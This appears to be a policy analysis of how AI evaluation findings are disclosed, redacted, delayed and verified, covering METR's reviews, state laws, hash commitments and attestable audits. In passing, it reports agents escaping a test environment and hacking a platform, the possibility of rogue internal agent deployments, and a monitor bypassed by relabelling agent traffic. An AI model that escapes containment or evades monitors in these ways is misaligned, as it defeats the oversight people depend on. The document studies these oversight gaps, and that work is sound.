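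A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific step, such as changing the model or restricting access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. For example, if a university showed that a chatbot gives dangerous advice when users write in Welsh, the developer's response would count if it announced that it had fixed the Welsh problem and credited the university. If it announced "improved multilingual safeguards", or fixed the problem without telling anyone, the finding would be recorded as unanswered.

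The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%. Companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring, but these assurances probably would not have counted either, because they were too general to link a repair to a particular finding. Companies may also have reasons to stay vague. A detailed description of a repair can reveal the original weakness, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company missed it.

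The Belfer Center study is strong evidence that the public usually can't trace what happened to a finding, but much weaker evidence about what companies did about it. It also can't show whether publishing the findings helped, because it doesn't compare them with findings that evaluators reported only in private. Companies might be more willing to fix privately reported problems because they avoid embarrassment, or less willing because they face no public scrutiny.

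Even when a company announces a repair, outsiders may be unable to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers' own reports often leave out how outside testers did their work, and that companies frequently update their systems without letting those testers examine them again. It also mentions some progress, including METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have run on each other's systems.

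Governments seem to have done little with the 211 findings. Casper and colleagues found that 40 had been taken up in policy, and only one case involved binding action. They suggest borrowing the formal procedures that industries such as food, drugs and transport use to respond to a problem and check the repair. A modest first step would be to require companies to publish a dated reply to every serious finding, stating whether they have fixed the problem, plan to fix it or dispute the finding. Companies could give the technical details to the evaluator alone.

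### Does sharing capability results lower risk?

Evaluators learn how capable models are, as well as where their safeguards are weak, and some people worry that publishing information about capabilities will speed up AI development. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to set up ARC Evals, argued in 2023 that sharing such information reduces risk on balance. He wanted evaluators to be more open about their test tasks and results, and about what models did well and badly. He thought they could even publish small improvements in design if these were hard to separate from the results.

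The argument for publication is that underestimating AI is dangerous. A developer that thinks its model is weak may not protect it properly from theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are also less likely to act if they don't know what models can do. Publication should help outsiders such as governments most, because developers already have a good sense of their models' abilities. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

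Christiano put the harm so low partly because faster progress now may mean slower progress later. If a published result attracts investment, developers will make the easy improvements sooner and have fewer left. Christiano guessed that each day of acceleration now would delay later progress by half a day, and that time would then be worth perhaps twice as much because researchers would be studying more dangerous systems. On those figures, losing ten days now gains five days later that are worth ten of today's, so the two cancel out. But Christiano considered any delay from zero to 0.9 of a day plausible. If the delay is 0.2 of a day, losing ten days now gains two later, worth four of today's, and the acceleration does net harm.

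Opponents of publication can reply that it is irreversible, while a withheld result can still be published later. They can also doubt that regulators learn more from a report than engineers do. Auto-GPT's creator was an engineer, and in Ding's model a public warning sometimes leads a competitor to speed up.

Christiano responded to the concern about irreversibility by arguing that secrecy isn't a safe default either, because a public that badly underestimates AI could stumble into a catastrophe. He also doubted that engineers' inventions, such as Auto-GPT, depended much on published reports.

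Christiano's argument depends on how much outsiders do with what they learn, and events since 2023 offer it only mixed support. Governments have acted on few findings, so published results seem to have had less influence than the argument would lead us to hope. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026, but this followed a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Christiano had allowed for this, since he expected information about capabilities to be a main driver of policy unless there were major warning shots.

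Cotra nevertheless wants more of the evidence on risk to be public. Researchers don't yet have settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. If only a few approved experts see the evidence, they will have to rely on their own judgment, which nobody else will be able to check.

Christiano's argument was mainly about AI systems escaping human control. He weighed better understanding against faster progress, and left out the help that a report might give a terrorist. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want evaluators to withhold attack instructions, as GAO did. It is harder to decide whether to publish detailed accounts of how testers got a model to perform well, because they could help a regulator understand the danger and also help a competitor build a better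 product.

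## How AI evaluation results are released now

GAO needed no permission to test the four chatbots because they were public products, so it decided for itself what to leave out of its report. Evaluators need a company's permission to see its unreleased models or internal records, and the company can set conditions on what they publish. Industry guidelines and a few laws also influence who sees which results.

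### Three tiers for biology tests

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published voluntary guidelines for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The guidelines reflect the early thinking of the Forum's member companies. They sort 18 kinds of information into three tiers, and eight of the 18 can change tier depending on the result.

| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that depend on the result |
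|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, background of any human participants, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks | Detailed test methods | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed interpretation, techniques for getting more out of the model |
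| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

For a test of how well a model solves problems in virology experiments, the public would learn the model's score, how human participants did and the kind of questions asked. The report would include one sample question, without the name of the virus if that was hazardous. Trusted networks would get the detailed test design and an interpretation of the results. If a tester found a prompt that made the model give dangerous instructions, only people who needed it to protect others would see it, such as the developer and possibly a government security agency.

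The trusted networks can include other AI developers as well as government agencies and selected researchers. A company that wants to keep something from its rivals therefore has a commercial reason to put it in tier 3, even if a government scientist could safely read it.

The guidelines are unclear about how long a weakness should stay secret. The forum suggests sharing it more widely once the developer has repaired it or after a preset time, such as 12 months. But a passage on methods of analysis says findings pointing to an exploitable weakness should stay out of public reports until someone fixes it, with no time limit. Under that rule, a developer could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by not repairing it.

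The forum also doesn't say whether "more widely" means to the public or only to the trusted networks. If a weakness is still unfixed after 12 months, sharing it only with the trusted networks seems better, because that would put some pressure on the developer without giving every attacker a working prompt.

### Worse results, thinner reports

The forum's guidelines allow a developer to keep most potentially harmful information private once a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose two developers run the same biology test, and both set the threshold for concern at 40%. Under the guidelines, a developer whose model scores 30% could publish the score, the method, a sample question and the model's name, while one whose model scores 70% could publish only that the risk is high.

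A thin report does little to hide the result. Suppose one model in ten crosses a threshold, and every model that crosses gets a thin report. If 5% of the other models also get thin reports, perhaps because their developers were in a hurry, a reader who sees a thin report can infer a 69% chance that the model crossed.

It also matters who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the amount of detail in a public report depends on that judgment, a developer with a borderline result can choose how much to disclose.

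A developer could avoid much of this by deciding before a test what the public report will contain. Basic details of method don't become dangerous when a model does well. Hazardous details would stay out of every report, including the reassuring ones. Developers could still add detail when they claim that a model lacks an ability, as some of the forum's experts want, but an alarming result would no longer reduce the minimum they publish.

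### What four sets of rules require

Companies can ignore the forum, but some reporting is now compulsory. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table lists what these rules require of developers of the most powerful models.

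| Rules | For the public | For officials or auditors | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, and reports of critical safety incidents | Public report by the model's release; summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
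| New York, RAISE Act | A safety plan | Reports of safety incidents and of internal AI use | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework that explains how the developer uses outside assessors | Access for an independent auditor who checks compliance | Audit every year |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk | The full documents, for the EU's AI Office | Model report normally by the time the model goes on the market |

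These rules use tiered disclosure more than deferral. Officials get more detail than the public, but the public doesn't automatically get that detail later.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information it removed and why. Unlike a fund manager who wants confidential treatment, the developer doesn't need a regulator's permission first.

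The European summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make safeguards less effective. Companies that sign the Code must keep their documentation for ten years after putting a model on the market. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record each test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it, and to keep the records for as long as they offered the model and five years afterwards. The governor signed the act after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

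Records that developers have to keep are useful to investigators with the power to demand them. But after five years, a Californian developer may delete the text it withheld, whereas the Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after about the same time. For the public to eventually see developers' records, lawmakers would have to add a release date.

SB 53 also lets developers use the same redaction power to protect trade secrets and public safety. Developers could label each redaction with the reason for it, because the two kinds of secret stay sensitive for different lengths of time. An attack prompt becomes much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the weakness it exploits, but a training method may keep its commercial value for years.

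Illinois relies most on outside checks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that SB 315 requires the annual audit in addition to the developer's own account of how it uses third parties. But the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so it need not repeat any model tests. The EU Code, by contrast, asks for qualified independent evaluators to take part in the tests themselves.

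A disclosure system built around product releases can easily miss models that a company uses only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about these models. They suggest that companies report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Companies would also tell regulators and auditors immediately how an internal model is related to their public ones, and tell the public after a short delay.

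Like a lag in financial reporting, delayed disclosure would protect the developer's plans while they are most valuable to competitors, and outsiders could still check later whether the developer had described the model honestly.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator needs access to the company to check whether a legally required summary is accurate. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work in the developer's offices with much the same access as its own staff. Charnock and colleagues date the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents.

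When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Anthropic's staff also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

The terms on which METR can publish have varied widely, even within 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's view of whether its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. METR's *Independent Assessment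 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Publication | What the company could stop or remove | What METR told readers about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Its own participation, without public notice, until it approved the use of its information; any non-public information about itself | Only redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
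| OpenAI investigation, August | Any non-public information beyond an agreed outline of the work and its terms | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report didn't describe |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The whole review or any part of it | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| Research-speed assessment, 5 November | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed material, and which conclusions depended on it |

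#### The report on four companies

For the Frontier Risk Report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could make these deployments hard to shut down.

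None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response. But a company could have quietly left the project earlier. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because its monitoring didn't work, the public would have read about four companies whose monitoring looked better than the industry's, without knowing that a fifth had taken part.

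METR was unusually open about how much it depends on good relations with the companies. It says this dependence influenced both the silent exit option and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they leave readers unable to tell which of the four companies manages these risks best.

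#### The investigation at OpenAI

METR worked on the OpenAI investigation with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but stayed for six. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators still couldn't query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

A 91-page report, mostly about events between 7 and 13 July, appeared on 26 August, about six weeks later. OpenAI published a 37-page report the same day (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths). A long, detailed account can therefore be published in less than a year.

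The main findings seem to have survived OpenAI's redactions, since METR says its report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on more than secrets, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, according to METR (2026). Readers can't tell whether a change of tone made a passage fairer or merely softer. OpenAI could instead publish its comments beside the report, where readers could judge them.

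Some criticism is published despite company influence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research. METR thought the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### Who edits the report

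In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) quotes two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

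According to the two people cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms that were still learning how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

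The sources were anonymous and the talks were moving quickly, so the story is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what they finally agreed. Anthropic's reply also fits poorly with the misalignment review that appeared a week later. Although METR had worked with Anthropic several times by then, Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company could have vetoed that review entirely. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything. METR had agreed to those terms before the company announced its new approach, and METR expects different terms in future.

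Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would get desks, company laptops and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

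A company without a veto can't stop a report from being published, which is an improvement. But the power to redact can be almost as strong as a veto if it covers most of the evidence, as METR's next report showed.

#### The redactions of November

In its assessment of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

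METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about much of it.

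Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A table showing what speeds up AI research would help rivals speed up theirs, and faster progress by everyone could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so a company that cared only about profits would redact much the same information.

The evidence also needed expert interpretation. METR says that much of it could be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. This strengthens the case for letting more people see it. A single honest reader may be enough when the data are clear, but if they are ambiguous, outsiders will want to know whether a second group of experts would agree. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, which would provide a second opinion without informing competitors if Congress could keep it secret.

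#### Two versions of one estimate

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report contains a clearer case of an omission that protected only the company. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, said it was more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

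According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence could be true and still mislead readers about how confident Anthropic was. Learning that the company was unsure whether the answer was 1.9 or 2.1 probably would not have helped a rival train a better model. A developer that shortens a report for the public can leave out the evidence for an estimate and still include its margin of error.

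### A proposal for quarterly reports

The paper on embedded assessments, led by researchers at GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, proposes standard terms to replace these individual deals. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay at each company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The process would work as follows:

1. The evaluators write a report that gives their findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations the company hasn't yet acted on.
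2. The company sees the draft and has a limited time to point out errors and request redactions.
3. It can redact only on narrowly defined grounds. An unfavourable finding is not a ground.
4. The evaluators keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions.
5. The company publishes which recommendations it will adopt and how, and later reports its progress.

If a serious problem remains unresolved, the evaluators would take it to the company's board or a similar body. In the worst cases, they could send a government agency a largely unredacted report. This would partly correct the problem with the biology tiers, because officials would receive more information when results were worse, even if the public still saw less.

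The company's response would also address one of the complaints in the Belfer Center study, which usually couldn't find a public reply linked to a particular finding. Quarterly reports would make it easy to see when a recommendation had gone unanswered three times in a row.

#### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to worry about such reports. Embedded evaluators may see how a company trains its models, divides its computing power and restricts its agents. They may also accidentally see things unrelated to their work. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

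Sharing board minutes or an incident report with an outsider can also create legal trouble, because a court may then order their disclosure. Employees who expect an evaluator to read their messages may move sensitive conversations elsewhere, just as some Federal Reserve members may have settled their disagreements outside the recorded meeting. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to host one.

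Charnock and colleagues propose controls on evaluators to address most of these points. Evaluators could use company laptops, leave their notes on site and wait before joining a competitor. They could also inspect a random sample of training tasks instead of the whole collection, since the tasks are valuable to a rival mainly in bulk.

Some controls would harm the assessment. Reuters reports that the talks covered having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Engineers may be less willing to admit a problem to evaluators while a colleague takes notes. Separate teams for each laboratory would prevent some leaks but make it harder to notice that one company's monitoring is much worse than another's.

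For companies that won't accept these terms, the paper discusses an exit clause that would let the company block the findings but still let the evaluators publish the purpose and dates of their visit. This is much better than a silent exit, because readers would at least know that an evaluation had taken place and that the company had withheld the result.

#### How narrow is narrow?

The proposal's effect depends heavily on what companies may redact. Charnock and colleagues refer to a list by Amodei that would let a company remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Most of what Anthropic removed in November would probably count as commercially sensitive. A company could therefore comply fully with the proposed rule and still withhold the most informative evidence.

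The grounds would restrict companies more if someone other than the company applied them. The evaluators could do so, and the company could appeal to a lawyer or former judge whom both sides trusted. The company could also be required to show what a competitor would gain from each passage, much as fund managers have to justify secrecy to the SEC for each position.

#### The calendar as a delay

Quarterly reporting also delays disclosure, and the length of the delay depends on when evaluators find a weakness. If they found one on 2 January, the company would have nearly three months to repair it before a report on 31 March. If they found one on 28 March, it would have only three days.

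The evaluators could list every open weakness in the next report, with the date they found it and a rough measure of its severity, but hold back the details until the following quarter. The company would then have at least three months for repairs and at most about six. Readers would see immediately if old weaknesses were accumulating. The three-month minimum is close to the 90 days that Project Zero gives software makers, and the evaluators could extend it if the company showed progress.

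### Whom a delay protects

Delaying disclosure most clearly protects the public when the result describes a weakness that has not been fixed. During its visit to Anthropic in March, METR found that one monitoring system checked only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic another label, so the system no longer checked it. Before Anthropic fixed this, a published description could have helped a dishonest employee, an intruder or an agent that came across the text. After the fix, publishing the description carried little risk and allowed other companies to check their own systems for the same mistake.

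Hazardous biological details may never be safe to publish, but companies can still show them to regulators and vetted auditors. If a company refuses to show them even to a government specialist who can store them safely and doesn't build models, it is probably protecting something other than public safety.

Information about how to make AI research faster is harder to judge. Withholding it may slow a dangerous race, as Anthropic argues, and certainly helps the company that withholds it. But this information goes out of date quickly. If competitors have adopted a training method or moved on to a better one a year later, publishing it no longer speeds anyone up. A company that wants secrecy only to avoid accelerating its rivals should be willing to set a date, perhaps 12 months away, for an independent reviewer to decide whether that reason still applies. A company that refuses to set any date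 is asking for permanent protection of its trade secrets, which it may have a right to, but it should give that as its reason.

Delaying disclosure protects only the company when the withheld information is the margin of error on an estimate, the fact that a test took place, the number of unfixed weaknesses or an evaluator's opinion that the evidence is poor. Attackers can't learn what to type from this information, and rivals can't learn what to build, but releasing it may embarrass the company or worry its investors.

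Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings. Suppose an evaluator finished a report critical of a company in May, the company sold shares in June and the report appeared in July. The buyers would have paid a price that didn't reflect the findings, and the two-month delay would have moved money from them to the company and its existing shareholders. A simple rule would be to publish the evaluator's main conclusions before any sale of shares and delay only the dangerous details.

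## Technical means of checking a withheld result

If a developer withholds a report for a year, someone could soften an awkward sentence or remove a page before readers see it. A hash commitment published at the start lets readers detect such changes without revealing the report early. The method requires almost no resources, and Anthropic used it in 2026 for thousands of unpublished software flaws.

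### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can compute the code quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to find two files with the same code.

A tester would use the function like this:

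1. The tester writes the report and saves the exact file.
2. It adds a long random number and keeps both secret.
3. It computes the hash of the report and the number together, and publishes only the hash.
4. When the delay ends, it publishes the report and the number. Readers compute the hash themselves and compare it with the one published earlier.

If the hash of the released report matches the hash published earlier, nobody has changed the report since that hash appeared. Correcting a single typo would produce a different hash, so the tester has to publish corrections separately.

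The random number prevents rivals from guessing the result from its hash. Suppose a report says only "Biology test: 58% correct". Without the random number, a rival who knew the format could hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and find the match in less than a second. A 32-byte random number has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try. If the tester loses the number, readers can't check the report.

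Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each of the company's hashes and doesn't mention a random number. Leaving one out probably does little harm here, because an outsider would have to guess each record's technical description word for word. It would be a serious mistake if a record gave only a model's name and whether it had passed.

### Opening one part of a report

A tree of hashes lets readers check one part of a document without seeing the rest, which a single hash of the whole document doesn't allow. Suppose a report has four parts: a summary, the method, the prompts that worked and a severity rating. The tester adds a separate random number to each part and hashes each result, which gives four codes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*. It then hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the root,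 which is the only code it publishes.

To reveal only the method, the tester releases it with its random number and the codes *a* and *cd*. A reader computes *b* from the method and its random number, combines *a* and *b* to get *ab*, combines that with *cd*, and checks that the result matches the root. The reader learns nothing about the prompts. Revealing one part out of 1,024 requires only ten extra codes.

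Each part needs its own random number because opening one part exposes the hash of its neighbour. If the tester opened the prompts, readers would see *d*, the hash of the severity rating. The rating can take only a few values, so without a random number readers could work it out immediately.

Anthropic uses a simple version of this idea. Each record includes a separate hash of the demonstration attack, so the company can publish the record and keep the attack secret. The rest of the record is hashed as a single block. Anthropic publishes severity ratings before it opens a record, and readers can't check those ratings against the hash until the record is open. A tree would let them check the ratings earlier.

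### Anthropic's hashes of secret software flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described flaws that an Anthropic model found in widely used software. More than 99% of them had no patch yet, so the researchers could describe only a few. They published the hashes of 15 documents, including attacks on web browsers and reports on cryptography software, and promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

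The deadline was 20 August for any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, the day of the post. All 15 hashes were still unopened on Anthropic's page on 17 July, which the promise allowed. It is unclear whether the company opened them later.

The evidence is better for a much larger list, the disclosure ledger that Anthropic started on 22 May. It contained 7,349 hashes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers, it adds severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the record so that anyone can recompute the hash.

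Anthropic has opened many of these entries, though slowly at first. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 27 fixed flaws in June, nearly three weeks after the launch. Ten other entries had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still closed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects by September.

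Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone could repeat these counts from the public ledger. The counts also revealed some poor record-keeping. Anthropic reported in its summary that 421 flaws had been patched, more than twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. The company had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the "public reveal" dates didn't match the days when readers could first see the entries. These discrepancies could easily be clerical, and nobody could have noticed them without a public list.

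#### Whose date is it?

In May, Anthropic said the hashes could prove both that a finding existed and when the company had committed to it. By November, it was warning that the "date committed" came from its own records and could be earlier than the date it computed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date when someone else first saved a copy of the ledger.

A time-stamping service would fix this. The developer sends it the hash, and the service signs the hash together with the current date and time, without ever seeing the report. The developer could also include the hash of last month's list in this month's list, so that it couldn't later remove an old entry without altering every list since.

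The joint statement on cryptography of 5 December contains no hash. If Anthropic and OpenAI had time-stamped a hash of the documents on the day they told the US government, they could eventually prove that they had reported the weaknesses promptly. A hash published now could show only that the documents existed by December. The weaknesses are unlikely to make such a hash unreliable, because Anthropic's ledger uses functions from the SHA-3 family, as do the post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected.

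### What a hash can't prove

Anyone can hash a false report as easily as a true one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files they hashed "could be empty". To find out whether a result is true, an outsider needs to repeat the test or watch it being done.

The outsider may also need access to the model's internal workings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a dishonest developer that sometimes replaced a model's answer with its answer to a different input. They trained 1,500 small models and tried to detect the swaps. Access to the models' internal workings helped more than extra queries or computing power. Large language models might behave differently, but a hash would not have revealed any of the swaps, because it would have matched the swapped answers.

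A commitment still fixes a claim that someone can later compare with other evidence. Anthropic's records include the severity rating that its model Claude first gave each flaw. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't know. The hashes can't show whose ratings were right, but they prevent Anthropic from lowering Claude's original ratings without detection.

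#### Results that nobody committed

A developer can also commit to a flattering result and leave the others out. If a model has a one in 20 chance of passing a safety test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The developer could hash only the successful attempt, and everything it published would be authentic. It could also hash one report that the model passed and another that it failed, then reveal whichever suited it.

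The remedy is to register each test before running it. The developer would give an outside registry the model version, the number of questions and attempts, the passing score and the date the results are due. The registry would number the entries, and the developer would have to account for each one. The developer could keep a sensitive plan secret by registering only a hash of it.

Registration is harder for red-teaming, because testers change their approach as they learn what works. They can still register the dates of a session, the number of testers and the hours they plan to spend, and promise to log every successful attack. Even then, a developer can try a test privately and register it only if it expects a good result. An outside tester with no stake in the result has less reason to do this.

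Anthropic's ledger shows how hard it is for outsiders to spot an omission. In June it didn't include a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had announced in April. Garrity noticed the omission because the flaw was already public, and Anthropic had added it by November. An outsider could not have noticed that a flaw was missing if it was still secret.

#### Reports that nobody opens

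A developer might never publish the document, either because it says it has lost the file or because it goes out of business. An outside custodian that holds a copy can prevent this. The custodian should check on the day it receives the copy that the file is readable, is a genuine report and matches the public hash, which would rule out an empty file. The laws that require developers to keep unredacted records leave the only copy with the developer.

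Each extra copy of a dangerous document increases the risk of theft. To limit this risk, the tester can encrypt the copy and split the key among three organisations so that any two can open it. The custodian also needs enough expertise to understand the document. A group of 21 cryptographers formed in late November is one candidate to review the documents on the cryptographic weaknesses. According to *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), the group aims to assess advances in code-breaking and advise on disclosure.

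Custody works best when the custodian publishes the report on a set date unless an independent reviewer agrees to wait. Anyone who wants to keep it secret for longer then has to argue for that. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, as it stood in August 2025, makes secrecy the default for flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI keeps them private unless the vendor agrees to publication, attackers are already using the flaw, or OpenAI decides that publication is necessary to protect itself, its customers or the public interest.

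Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws reported before 2027. For later reports, the deadline falls to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic can extend these deadlines in what it calls extenuating circumstances. It promises to explain any extension but does not need outside approval.

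If a result contains details that may never be safe to publish, the custodian should by default release only the harmless parts. With a tree of hashes, readers can check those parts and see that others are missing. A public log could list each missing part, the category of reason for its removal, who approved the removal and when a reviewer will look at it again. If a missing part is later published, readers can use its hash to check that it is the part the developer removed.

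The log should cover withdrawn reports too. Anthropic never deletes a hash, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing the contents, the public sees only the hash, the date and a mark showing the withdrawal. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, more than the number of fixed flaws. Some of these may be innocent, since the company also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash. But readers can't tell whether an entry was withdrawn because it was edited or because it was embarrassing, so a custodian should inspect a sample.

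### Running a test without revealing the questions

If a developer doesn't want to share its model and a tester doesn't want to share its questions, they could run the test on a machine that neither can look inside. Some processors have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one to run safety benchmarks on a small language model.

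The protected area starts from public software, and the processor signs a statement identifying what is running. After checking this statement, the developer sends its model and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the protected area can decrypt them. The protected area runs the test and releases a single score, along with a second signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. This second statement is kept in a public log. Users who later run the model in the same kind of environment can check that it is the one that got the score.

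The signed statement goes further than an ordinary commitment because it links the score to a particular model and set of questions. The developer can't report a score from a different model, and it can't train its model on the questions because it hasn't seen them.

The table compares the costs Schnabl and colleagues measured. All three versions used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but the first two used a compressed copy to save memory.

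| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

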